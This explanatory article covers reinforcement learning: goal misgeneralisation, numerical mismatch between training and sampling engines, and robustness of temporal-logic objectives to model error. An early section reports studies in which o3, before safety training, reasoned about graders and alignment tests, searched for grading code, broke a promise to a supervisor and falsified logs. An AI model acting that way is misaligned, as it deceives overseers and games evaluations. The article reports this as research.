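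Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system stays competent but seems to have a different goal from the one its designers intended. An example is a robot that drives smoothly to the wrong room, as opposed to one that loses its competence and skids into a wall on a wet floor. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

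In those levels, running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward, so the reward did not favour learning either one. If the designers had moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2% of its reward, so the reward would have favoured coin-seeking only weakly.

What an agent learns in such a case depends on the learning method. Maier and colleagues point to deep learning's bias toward simple features. A vision model trained on images of insects mostly on leaves may associate the leaves with the insects, and then fail to recognise an insect against an unusual background. Far more functions fit a finite data set than are optimal for the situations the model will meet, and a larger data set rules out only some of the suboptimal ones.

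### Reward as a multiplier

It is tempting to think that an agent trained with rewards must at least want reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against this in 2022. In his view, reward shapes an agent without automatically becoming its target. The rule that changes the weights in policy-gradient training, the method behind most reinforcement learning of language models, makes the point clear. If the model produces a response y and receives the reward R(y), then

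change in weights ∝ R(y) ∇ log π(y)

The reward only determines how far the weights move in the direction that makes a given response more likely. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it. When a delivery earns the robot a reward, training strengthens whatever computation led to the delivery. That computation may concern doors, parcels or something else that happened to precede the reward.

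This shows that training can produce a high-scoring agent that does not seek reward, but not that it usually will. Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's point in their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), but expect reinforcement learning to favour models that keep track of their grader, the program that scores their answers. A model trained on thousands of different tasks may find few strategies that work on all of them, and working out what the grader rewards is one.

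### Whether models learn to follow the grader

The training of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, provides some evidence for this. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. The researchers used another model to read o3's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers, and flag reasoning about how a task was scored, rewarded or monitored.

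Such reasoning became more common on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. The share of samples in which the model explicitly said that a task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, because in one test about falsifying logs, the share of samples with such reasoning rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also more often searched its environment for a grading program.

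A model can write about its grader without acting on what it writes, and it can act on assumptions about the grader that it never mentions. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore measured something else, namely whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Their experiment on honesty went as follows:

1. They generated a large set of invented documents, such as articles and memos. According to these, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty.
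2. They generated a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They took a saved copy of o3 from early in the capability training and another from late in it, and trained a version of each on each set of documents.
4. Every version then faced a coding task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using it.

The documents set the grader against the leadership for a good reason. If they had described only the grader's preference, a model that wanted to please its developers might have inferred that the developers shared it. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise:

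| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues use log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) for a rate p, for their main measurements because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, gave the same pattern.

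The experiments also covered harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's preference influenced the model's choices more as training went on, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When two of those other sources conflicted with each other, the model's choices changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

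The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the weak training of that model, whose original version already favoured the grader.

The late copy of o3 broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards completion as it had before reading any documents, so most of the difference comes from the version that learned that the grader rewards honesty. Another possible explanation is that later copies absorb documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none accounts for the results, though they can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents. The results also don't show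 whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it for some further purpose.

These results describe o3 before its safety training, not the released model. In the test about falsifying logs, safety training reduced misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7% of samples and reasoning about grading or oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for the intended reasons or only stopped writing down other reasons. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader gets the same reward as one that follows the developers, so training on that reward doesn't correct the first model.

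### Rounding and the order of additions

One part of the gap between training and use can be measured precisely, because it is a difference between two computations of the same network. Nobody can measure exactly how far a network's goal is from the intended one.

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which is a binary version of scientific notation:

± 1.m × 2ᵉ

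The mantissa m holds the binary digits after the point and determines how finely the format can distinguish nearby numbers. The exponent e determines how large or small a number can be. Two common formats use 16 bits in total, one of them for the sign, and divide the rest differently:

| | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 5 | 8 |
| Mantissa bits | 10 | 7 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.000977 | 1.007812 |
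| Largest number | about 66,000 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Most large language models are trained in BF16, because its wide range prevents very large numbers from overflowing and very small ones from becoming zero. But the gaps between neighbouring values are eight times wider than in FP16.

Rounding after every operation makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a 4-bit format whose positive numbers are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. There, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2, because the format rounds 2.5 to 2. BF16 has the same problem with larger numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256, but adding 2 at once gives 258.

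A graphics processor splits a long sum into pieces and may split it differently depending on how many requests it is handling. Different splits can produce different rounding errors, so the same network can give slightly different answers to the same question. These differences can also undermine a proof about the network that assumes exact arithmetic.

### Two engines for the same weights

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many responses and then learns from them. Most developers use separate programs for the two jobs. A sampling engine writes each response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A training engine then processes the whole response at once to calculate how the weights should change. Both engines load the same weights and should assign the same probability to every token, but they calculate it differently.

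*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model solving a maths problem. The sampling engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". After "states", the training engine assigned a probability of about 0.56 to a colon and a line break, making them more likely than "that". Differences this large are rare. The two engines assign nearly the same probability to most tokens, but in a typical batch a few probabilities differ by a factor of up to about 2.7.

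Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, describe two effects on training. Let π(y) be the probability that the training engine gives to a response y, and let μ(y) be the probability that the sampling engine gives to it. Training is supposed to raise the average reward under π:

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

Because ∇π = π ∇ log π, the direction of steepest increase is

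∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y)

But the responses come from the sampling engine, so the training program in fact calculates

g = Σ μ(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y)

Qi and colleagues call this the *biased gradient*. Its error is

g − ∇J = Σ (μ(y) − π(y)) R(y) ∇ log π(y)

Suppose the model can give only two responses, A and B, and a single weight sets the log-odds of A. The training engine gives A the probability p and the sampling engine gives it q. If both responses earn a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, and ∇J is zero. The calculated gradient, however, is

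g = q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

With p = 0.50 and q = 0.51, each update makes A slightly more likely. The sampling engine then loads the new weight and, if its rounding always favours A, q exceeds p again. If the rounding always adds 0.04 to A's log-odds and the learning rate is 0.1, p rises to about 0.72 within 1,000 steps, although A is no better than B.

Marek and Ryabinin call this effect *drift* and identify it as the main reason training becomes unstable. The size of the drift depends on the average reward, and their experiments fit this. They deliberately made small changes to the sampling engine's weights and compared several ways of assigning rewards. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 or 0, and most stable when they subtracted each question's average reward.

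The other effect is the *deployment gap*. Users receive responses from the sampling engine, but training finds the weights that are best for the training engine:

arg max E_μ[R] ≠ arg max E_π[R], over all weights θ

Suppose one weight sets how far from a door the robot stops, and the best distance is 50 cm. If the program that runs on the robot always adds 2 cm to the distance the training engine calculates, perfect training will produce a robot that stops 52 cm from the door.

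### Weighting the responses and changing the format

A standard statistical method, importance weighting, removes the bias from the gradient. It multiplies each response's contribution by π(y)/μ(y), so that μ cancels out:

Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · R(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇J

The weight of a long response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small variations in the ratios can make the weight vary widely. If the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of only 0.01, the logarithm of the weight for an 8,000-token response has a standard deviation of about 0.9. A typical weight is then too high or too low by a factor of about 2.4, and a few extreme responses can dominate an update. Developers therefore cap the weights (truncation) or discard responses whose weights are too large. Both methods make training steadier but bring back some of the bias.

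Qi and colleagues tested these corrections on 1,460 maths questions. They chose questions that the model already answered correctly in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a sound training method should eventually get nearly all of them right. GRPO, the algorithm in the first three rows, compares each response with others to the same question:

| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | What happened |
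|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% in two software frameworks | Collapsed |
| GRPO, truncated weights for each token | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO, discarding whole responses with large weights | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient with full weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the best BF16 method scored 34% and the FP16 method scored 39%. The mismatch between the engines was about 24 times smaller in FP16. FP16 did not make the original model noticeably better at maths, so the benefit seems to come from agreement between the engines rather than more accurate arithmetic. Another experiment supports this. With BF16 training, switching only the sampling engine to a 32-bit format also prevented collapse but made sampling nearly three times slower.

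FP16 has a drawback too, because its narrow range can turn small gradients into zero. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss by a large number before calculating the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number.

### What causes the mismatch, and what remains of it

Changing the format reduces the mismatch without removing it, so we can't use it to measure how much harm the mismatch does alone. The study with the "The problem states" example tested this with a sampling engine called VeXact, which gives exactly the same probabilities as the training engine because it uses the same code and always adds numbers in the same order. When a 30-billion-parameter model was trained with an ordinary sampling engine, training began to fail after 280 steps, and the reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753. Since nothing else differed, the mismatch must have caused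 the failure.

After each of the first ten updates of a smaller model, the researchers checked whether each token's probability had moved in the direction set by its reward. With the ordinary engine, 17.3% had moved the wrong way, compared with none under VeXact. Truncating token weights and discarding some responses together came close to the VeXact result. However, the researchers tested only mathematical tasks, and they had VeXact as a reference when judging the corrections.

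The training and sampling engines may not need to agree perfectly. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, traced collapses in BF16 training to differences in where the two engines round. One engine may keep an intermediate result in 32 bits until the end of several operations, while the other rounds it to BF16 after each one. Ke and colleagues matched the training engine's rounding points to the sampling engine's in only one part of the network, which encodes token positions. This prevented collapse in all four models tested and lengthened training calculations by at most about 2%.

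The change reduced the average disagreement between the engines by only 3.4% to 22.1% in the three models where they measured it. The average size of the mismatch is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. Marek and Ryabinin's account suggests that this is because small errors in the same direction can build up, while larger random errors partly cancel. Ke and colleagues also found that the values at the affected points are unevenly spread between neighbouring BF16 numbers, which might produce such consistent errors.

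Mixture-of-experts models have a further problem because they contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A tiny rounding difference can make the two engines choose different experts, after which their calculations may diverge much further. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that rounding explains most of the small disagreements in such models, while different choices of experts greatly amplify the extreme ones.

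They also explain why a single cap on the weights treats tokens unequally. Let p be the training engine's probability for a token, and let q be the sampling engine's. If the odds p/(1 − p) are eᵋ times the odds q/(1 − q), the weight is

p/q = p + (1 − p)eᵋ

Suppose the training engine's odds are three times as high. The weight is then 2.8 for a token with p = 0.1, but only 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99. A cap of 2 would cut the weight of the first token and leave the second alone, although the engines disagree equally about both. Yu and colleagues therefore use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), which becomes stricter as the model becomes more confident, with λ = 2.3. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school-level maths problems and compared average accuracy on five sets of test questions:

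| Model | No correction | FP16 | Cap that depends on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 30.99% | 31.02% | 34.78% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.83% | 36.07% | 37.16% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.26% | 68.53% | 69.88% |

FP16 made almost no difference in this comparison, whereas Qi and colleagues had found that it clearly helped a mixture-of-experts model too. This may be because the uncorrected models here did not collapse, so FP16 had no collapse to prevent. Finer rounding also doesn't guarantee that the engines choose the same experts.

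Marek and Ryabinin's own correction subtracts from ∇ log π(y) the average of this gradient under the sampling engine, and uses no weights. In the example with responses A and B, that average is q − p, which is exactly the drift. The method did at least as well as importance weighting when the sampling engine used coarser numbers than the training engine, and its advantage grew as the numbers became coarser. When the difference between the engines was mild, training without any correction remained stable for 800 steps, so a mismatch does not always make training unstable.

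Developers sometimes accept a larger mismatch to make training faster. Writing responses can take about 80% of the time in a training run, and 8-bit numbers speed up this step. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a format with 3 mantissa bits for most of the sampling engine's calculations. This made sampling 10–20% faster for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30–50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Accuracy stayed close to that of BF16 when they used correction weights capped at 2, but the smaller model's accuracy fell noticeably without them. These weights correct the gradient for the 16-bit policy in the training engine, so the deployment gap remains if users later receive answers from the 8-bit engine.

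## Which objectives tolerate a slightly wrong model of the world

Rounding changes a network's probabilities only slightly, and the harm depends on how the changes add up. The same goes for errors in a model of the world. The delivery robot may plan with a model in which a corridor is perfectly safe, although in the real corridor each step carries a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. For some objectives, the best policy in a slightly wrong model is still nearly the best in the real building. For others, an error of any size can turn it into the worst. (Errors in the reward itself are a separate problem.)

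### Robust objectives

Let M be the true MDP, and let M′ be a model of it with the same states, actions and starting state. The two are δ-close if no transition probability differs by more than δ:

|P(s′ | s, a) − P′(s′ | s, a)| ≤ δ

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call an objective robust if, for every MDP M and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that any policy optimal in a model δ-close to M is ε-optimal in M. For a robust objective, a designer who can accept a regret of ε needs a model accurate only to within δ, though δ may depend on M.

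### Always and eventually

Many requirements concern a whole run, for example that the robot must never fall down the stairs. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for such requirements, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. Its formulas combine statements that are true or false at each step, using "not", "and", "or" and four temporal operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
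|---|---|---|
| X a | a holds at the next step | The door is open at the next step |
| F a | a holds eventually | The parcel arrives at some point |
| G a | a always holds | The robot never falls |
| a U b | a holds until b does, and b eventually does | The robot holds the parcel until someone takes it |

Operators can be nested. G F a means that a recurs forever, as when a robot keeps returning to its charger, and F G a means that a always holds from some point on. The value of a policy is the probability that its run satisfies the formula, without discounting, so a fall at step one million counts as much as a fall at step one.

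LTL is an attractive alternative to per-step rewards, which are hard to design. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, point out that some standard control problems can be written in LTL with only a few symbols. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up ("always up"), and driving a car up a mountain is F goal ("eventually at the goal").

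### How a tiny error ruins "always safe"

Suppose the robot patrols the building at night and chooses between the north and south corridors at every step. One corridor is safe. The other has an open stairwell, into which the robot falls with probability δ at each step, and it can't get out again. The objective is G safe. The model has the corridors the wrong way round:

| | Chance of a fall in the north corridor | Chance of a fall in the south corridor |
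|---|---|---|
| True building | 0 | δ |
| Model | δ | 0 |

In the model, the best policy is to always go south. In the true building, a robot that does this survives n steps with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The policy is therefore worth 0, while always going north is worth 1. With δ = 0.001, the robot has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. A smaller positive δ slows this decline but doesn't change either value. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) uses an example of this form.

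The definition of a robust objective allows δ to depend on the true MDP, but even a model with errors much smaller than the real risk is not good enough. Suppose the model has the risk in the south corridor exactly right but gives the north corridor a risk of one in a billion instead of zero. In this model the robot eventually falls whatever it does, so every policy is worth 0 and going south every time counts as optimal.

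The problem can also arise without such ties. Imagine the robot has a reckless action that always ends in a fall in the true building. In the model, this action ends in a fall with probability 1 − δ and otherwise takes the robot to a room where it is safe forever. If every other action in the model carries a risk of δ per step, the reckless action is the best choice, with a value of δ. In the true building, the reckless action is worth 0, while staying in the north corridor is worth 1. Alur and colleagues proved in 2021 that such a pair of MDPs exists for every δ.

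"Eventually" has the same weakness. A parcel with a tiny chance of arriving at each step will almost surely arrive at some point, but a parcel with zero chance never will.

### Discounted reward and the simulation lemma

Now give the robot a reward of 1 for each safe step, with γ = 0.99. Always going north is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Going south with a 0.001 chance of falling at each step is worth

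1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 91

The robot now loses about 9 points out of 100 because its model is wrong. A small chance of falling has the same effect as lowering the discount factor slightly, here from 0.99 to 0.98901.

The general result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the model's rewards. For each state and policy, add up the errors in the probabilities of all possible next states, and let ε_T be the largest such total. Then for every policy π, its true value V(π) and its value V̂(π) in the model satisfy

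|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

In the corridor example, ε_R is zero and ε_T is 0.002, because an error of 0.001 in the chance of falling also produces an equal error in the chance of staying safe.

The usual proof overestimates the error. It lets the model misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than the whole. Lobel and Parr instead follow the share on which the two distributions still agree, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. This gives a smaller bound, and they prove that it is the smallest possible:

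|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For γ = 0.99 and correct rewards, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Error in the chance of falling | Original bound | Smallest possible bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 |

No policy can be worth more than 100 here, so the original bound of 198 carries no information.

The lemma compares one policy in two MDPs, but a designer wants to know the regret of the policy that scored highest in the model. At worst, the model overestimates that policy's value by the full bound and underestimates the truly best policy's value by the same amount, so the regret is at most twice the bound. The regret shrinks to zero as the model improves, so discounted reward is a robust objective.

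How much model error a discounted objective tolerates depends on the discount factor γ. To guarantee regret of at most 1% of the highest possible value, ε_T must be below about 0.0001 for γ = 0.99 and below about 0.00001 for γ = 0.999. The tolerance shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, and Alur and colleagues note that the average reward over an endless run is not a robust objective.

Translating the formula "eventually deliver" into discounted rewards for training can change which policy is best. Suppose a slow route delivers the parcel for certain after 300 steps, and a gamble delivers it immediately with a probability of 10% and otherwise loses it. The route is worth 1 under the formula, and the gamble 0.1. With a reward of 1 on delivery and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the gamble is still worth 0.1, but the route is worth only 0.05. A high enough γ would make the route better again, but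 an even slower route would then cause the same problem. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward works for all transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. Changing the MDP as well doesn't allow a robust translation of "always safe", at least if each step of the new MDP takes a limited number of steps in the old one.

### Continuity and learning from finite data

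A robot that learns its model from experience always has a slightly wrong one. The usual standard for such learners is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For any ε and α, the learner must produce an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − α. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, α and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a condition on the objective that is sufficient for this. An objective f assigns a score to every infinite history w of states and actions. It is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a number of steps H such that

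|f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ ε whenever w and w′ agree on their first H steps

Discounted reward passes this test because distant rewards count for little. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the first 459 steps determine the total to within ε. "Always safe" fails because two histories can agree for any number of steps before the robot falls in one, which scores 0, and never falls in the other, which scores 1.

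The proof that continuity suffices turns the problem into one that ends after H steps:

1. Choose H so that whatever happens later changes the score by at most ε/3.
2. Replace the objective with one that reads only the first H steps and scores the history as if a fixed, arbitrary continuation followed.
3. Treat every history of up to H steps as a separate state. Pay nothing until step H, and then pay the score.
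4. Run an existing PAC algorithm for problems of fixed length until its policy is within ε/3 of the best for the new objective.

The replacement can cost ε/3 twice, once by overrating the learned policy and once by underrating the best one, so the total regret is at most ε. (The paper divides ε by two instead of three, which overlooks one of these errors but doesn't affect the theorem.)

Truncation also explains why continuous objectives are robust. A wrong model can misplace at most Hε_T/2 of the probability over the first H steps, and later steps hardly affect the score.

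The theorem gives little indication of how efficiently an objective can be learned. With 10 states, 4 actions and 459 steps, the construction has more than 10⁷³⁵ states. Discounted reward has much faster algorithms, but another continuous objective may not. Continuity also isn't necessary for an objective to be learnable. Yang and colleagues construct an objective that gives a score of 1 to every history except one, which has a pattern that no policy with finite memory could produce. This objective isn't continuous, but it is trivial to learn because every policy with finite memory is optimal. They conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, of the learnable objectives in the literature.

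### Which temporal formulas a system can learn

An LTL formula scores each history as 1 or 0. If the formula is uniformly continuous, there is some number of steps after which the score is always settled, because two histories that agree for that long must get the same score. Logicians call such formulas *finitary*. "Safe for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "always safe" and "eventually delivered" are not.

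In their 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. To see why the others fail, suppose that one of two unmarked buttons opens a door and the other locks it permanently. Each works with probability p per press, and otherwise nothing happens. The objective is to open the door eventually, and the learner can practise on copies of the door first. Until a press has some effect, the learner can only guess which button is which. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − α, it needs at least

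N ≥ log(2α) / log(1 − p)

presses. For α = 0.1, that is about 1,600 presses if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough.

The general proof shows that every non-finitary formula has a similar trap. Any such formula accepts (or rejects) some behaviour that repeats for ever, but a departure from it after any number of rounds would reverse the result. Under "always safe", for example, the robot may patrol safely for a million rounds and fall on the next. The trap is an MDP in which the departure has a tiny probability under one action and not under another.

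Yang and colleagues also tested several published learning algorithms on such problems. The number of samples needed to reliably find a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell, as the theorem predicts.

These results concern the worst case. Alur and colleagues observe that algorithms for LTL objectives often work well in practice and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible. The designer would still need to know that a particular building has this structure before relying on it.

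### Finite horizons and discounted logic

The simplest repair is to add a deadline. "Safe for the next 10,000 steps" is finitary, so a system can learn it, but it places no value on anything after step 10,000. A deadline can also make different objectives equivalent. On a finite run, "a happens again and again" and "a holds permanently from some point on" both mean only that a holds at the last step.

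Discounted temporal logic keeps the endless run but makes the score depend on time. In the version that Alur and colleagues studied in 2023, with a discount factor λ below 1, the two basic formulas score as follows:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Eventually a | λⁿ if a first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does |
| Always a | 1 − λⁿ if a first fails at step n, and 1 if it never does |

With discounting, a policy scores higher by succeeding sooner or failing later. A change in the distant future barely affects the score, so a PAC algorithm exists. If every operator uses the same discount factor λ, a discounted reward with finite memory gives exactly the same scores, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. If the discount factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

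Joining formulas with "and" can lead to unexpected behaviour because "and" takes the lower of the two scores. Suppose a robot must eventually deliver a parcel and always stay dry, but the addressee is on the other side of a puddle. The two requirements conflict, so ordinary LTL gives every policy a value of 0. With discounting at λ = 0.99, the best policy waits for about 69 steps and then crosses the puddle, scoring about 0.5. The designer probably wanted the robot either to cross at once or not to cross at all.

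Yang and colleagues also prove that geometric LTL, an earlier variant by Michael Littman and colleagues, is learnable. Its operators expire with a fixed probability at each step, so "always safe" means safe until the operator expires.

### Whether discounting permits late disasters

One objection to discounting a safety objective is that it can rank a certain disaster later above a small risk now. Suppose the robot's brakes can be serviced only at the start. Servicing carries a 1% risk of an immediate accident but otherwise makes the robot safe for ever. Without it, the brakes will certainly fail at step 500.

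| | Ordinary "always safe" | Discounted, λ = 0.99 | Discounted, λ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service the brakes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Skip the service | 0 | 0.993 | 0.049 |

With λ = 0.99, the best policy leads to certain disaster. Raising λ to 0.9999 fixes this case, but if the brakes failed at step 50,000 instead, skipping the service would again be the better choice. The higher λ also requires a model about 100 times as accurate for the same guarantee.

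The objection is weaker when the robot can still act later. At step 450, a failure at step 500 is only 50 steps away and lowers the score from 1 to about 0.39, so a robot that can still repair its brakes has a strong reason to do so. The objection remains serious when damage becomes unavoidable long before it happens.

The undiscounted formula also can't rank policies on real machines if every part has at least some fixed chance of breaking at each step. Every policy then eventually fails and is worth 0, so "always safe" gives the same value to a robot that lasts ten years and one that lasts ten seconds. The discounted version gives them different values.

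For irreversible damage, a deadline at the end of the machine's service life seems the better compromise, because a failure counts in full whenever it occurs before then. But a long deadline needs a very accurate model. If the robot takes one step per second for ten years at constant risk, a 1% chance of an accident over its life is about three in a hundred billion per step. The robot would have to drive for about a thousand years to expect one such accident, so the evidence would have to come from other sources, such as tests of individual parts.

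### Known lower bounds and learning in the limit

A designer can also keep the formula and make an assumption about the world. Suppose we know that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. If the robot then takes 6,905 steps along a corridor without falling, the corridor is very probably safe for good, because the probability of getting that far in a risky corridor is below 0.1%. Alur and colleagues cite PAC algorithms that rely on such a bound, and one that relies on knowing which transitions are possible.

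"Always safe" keeps its full meaning here, but the guarantee holds only in buildings where every accident is either impossible or fairly likely. A one-in-a-million fault violates this assumption, and such rare faults are a main reason for asking that something never happen. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) instead uses a measure of how quickly a policy's run shows whether it will satisfy the formula in the long run, but a designer would rarely know this measure either.

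Another option is to set no deadline for learning. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) settled an open question by proving that a system can learn, in the limit, optimal policies for every LTL formula without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. The method translates the formula into an average reward with a finite memory, then solves a series of discounted problems. The memory is necessary for objectives such as a car visiting a petrol station exactly once. A memoryless average reward can't distinguish one visit from none, because a single visit doesn't change the average over an endless run. A memory that records the number of visits as "none", "one" or "more" solves this.

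Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, work directly with the probability of reaching a goal, to which other LTL objectives can be reduced. Their algorithm guesses the bound that the PAC algorithms need:

1. In stage k, assume that the smallest non-zero transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ. Also set both the permitted regret and the permitted chance of failure to 1/2ᵏ.
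2. Collect enough samples to meet these targets if the assumption is right, and output the best policy found.
3. Go on to stage k + 1.

The assumption eventually becomes true. If the smallest probability is 0.001, it holds from stage 10 onwards, since 1/2¹⁰ is about 0.00098. The algorithm considers only finitely many simple policies, so the permitted regret eventually becomes small enough that only optimal ones meet it. The permitted chances of failure also have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage onwards, every policy the algorithm outputs is therefore optimal.

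This guarantee is stronger than one that only ensures values approach the optimum. It is also stronger than that of Majumdar and colleagues' 2025 algorithm, which still allows infinitely many suboptimal policies. In Palasamudram and colleagues' benchmarks, optimal policies appeared quickly. But the stage at which mistakes stop depends on the unknown probabilities, so an engineer who has to release the robot on a given day can't tell whether the algorithm has reached it.

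*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives the first near-optimal bounds on how much data a learner needs for one narrower class of objectives, when it can sample any action in any state from a simulator. The paper leaves several extensions open, including objectives with more than one constraint.

### Scores that measure the margin

LTL treats a robot that passes a stairwell with a centimetre to spare like one that stays two metres away. Signal temporal logic, which applies to measured quantities such as distance or speed, can also score by how much a run meets a requirement. For "always stay at least 0.5 metres from the stairs", the score is the smallest margin during the run:

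score = min over t of (distance at step t − 0.5)

If the robot's distances are 0.9, 0.6 and 1.2 metres, the score is 0.1. A positive score means the run met the requirement, and a negative score means it did not. "Eventually" takes the maximum over time instead of the minimum.

This score tolerates measurement errors. If every distance reading is wrong by at most 5 centimetres, the score is wrong by at most 0.05, so a measured score of 0.1 still proves that the robot kept its distance. Researchers call the score "robustness", but it doesn't make the objective robust to errors in transition probabilities. Over an endless run, one step towards the stairs can turn a high score negative, however long the robot has behaved well. Designers therefore combine the score with a deadline. Alur and colleagues describe one such method, by Derya Aksaray and colleagues, that turns these requirements into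 rewards over a fixed number of steps.

Averaging margins also changes which policy counts as best. Suppose one policy always keeps a margin of 0.2 metres, while another keeps a margin of 1 metre in 90% of runs but falls down the stairs in the rest, scoring −0.5. The second has the higher average, 0.85, even though it breaks the requirement in 10% of runs. Capping the score at 0.2 would reverse the order, because the second policy would then average only 0.13. The designer therefore has to decide how much extra distance is worth, which was unnecessary when the requirement was only "never fall down the stairs".

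## How to measure the error in a reward function

A robot with a perfect model of its building can still plan for the wrong reward. Its proxy reward may be a simplified formula or a neural network trained on people's ratings, and will rarely match the true reward everywhere. To decide whether the proxy is good enough, we need to measure how far it is from the true reward. The obvious measures can give a small distance despite a disastrous error, or a huge distance when the difference has no effect on behaviour.

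### A bound from the largest error

Suppose the true reward R and the proxy R̂ differ by at most ε for every state and action. Let V(π) and V̂(π) be the values of a policy under the two rewards, let π⋆ be the best policy under R, and let π̂ be the best policy under R̂. The two values of any policy then differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). As with a wrong model of the world, the regret of π̂ is at most twice this difference, because at worst the proxy overrates π̂ and underrates π⋆ by the full amount:

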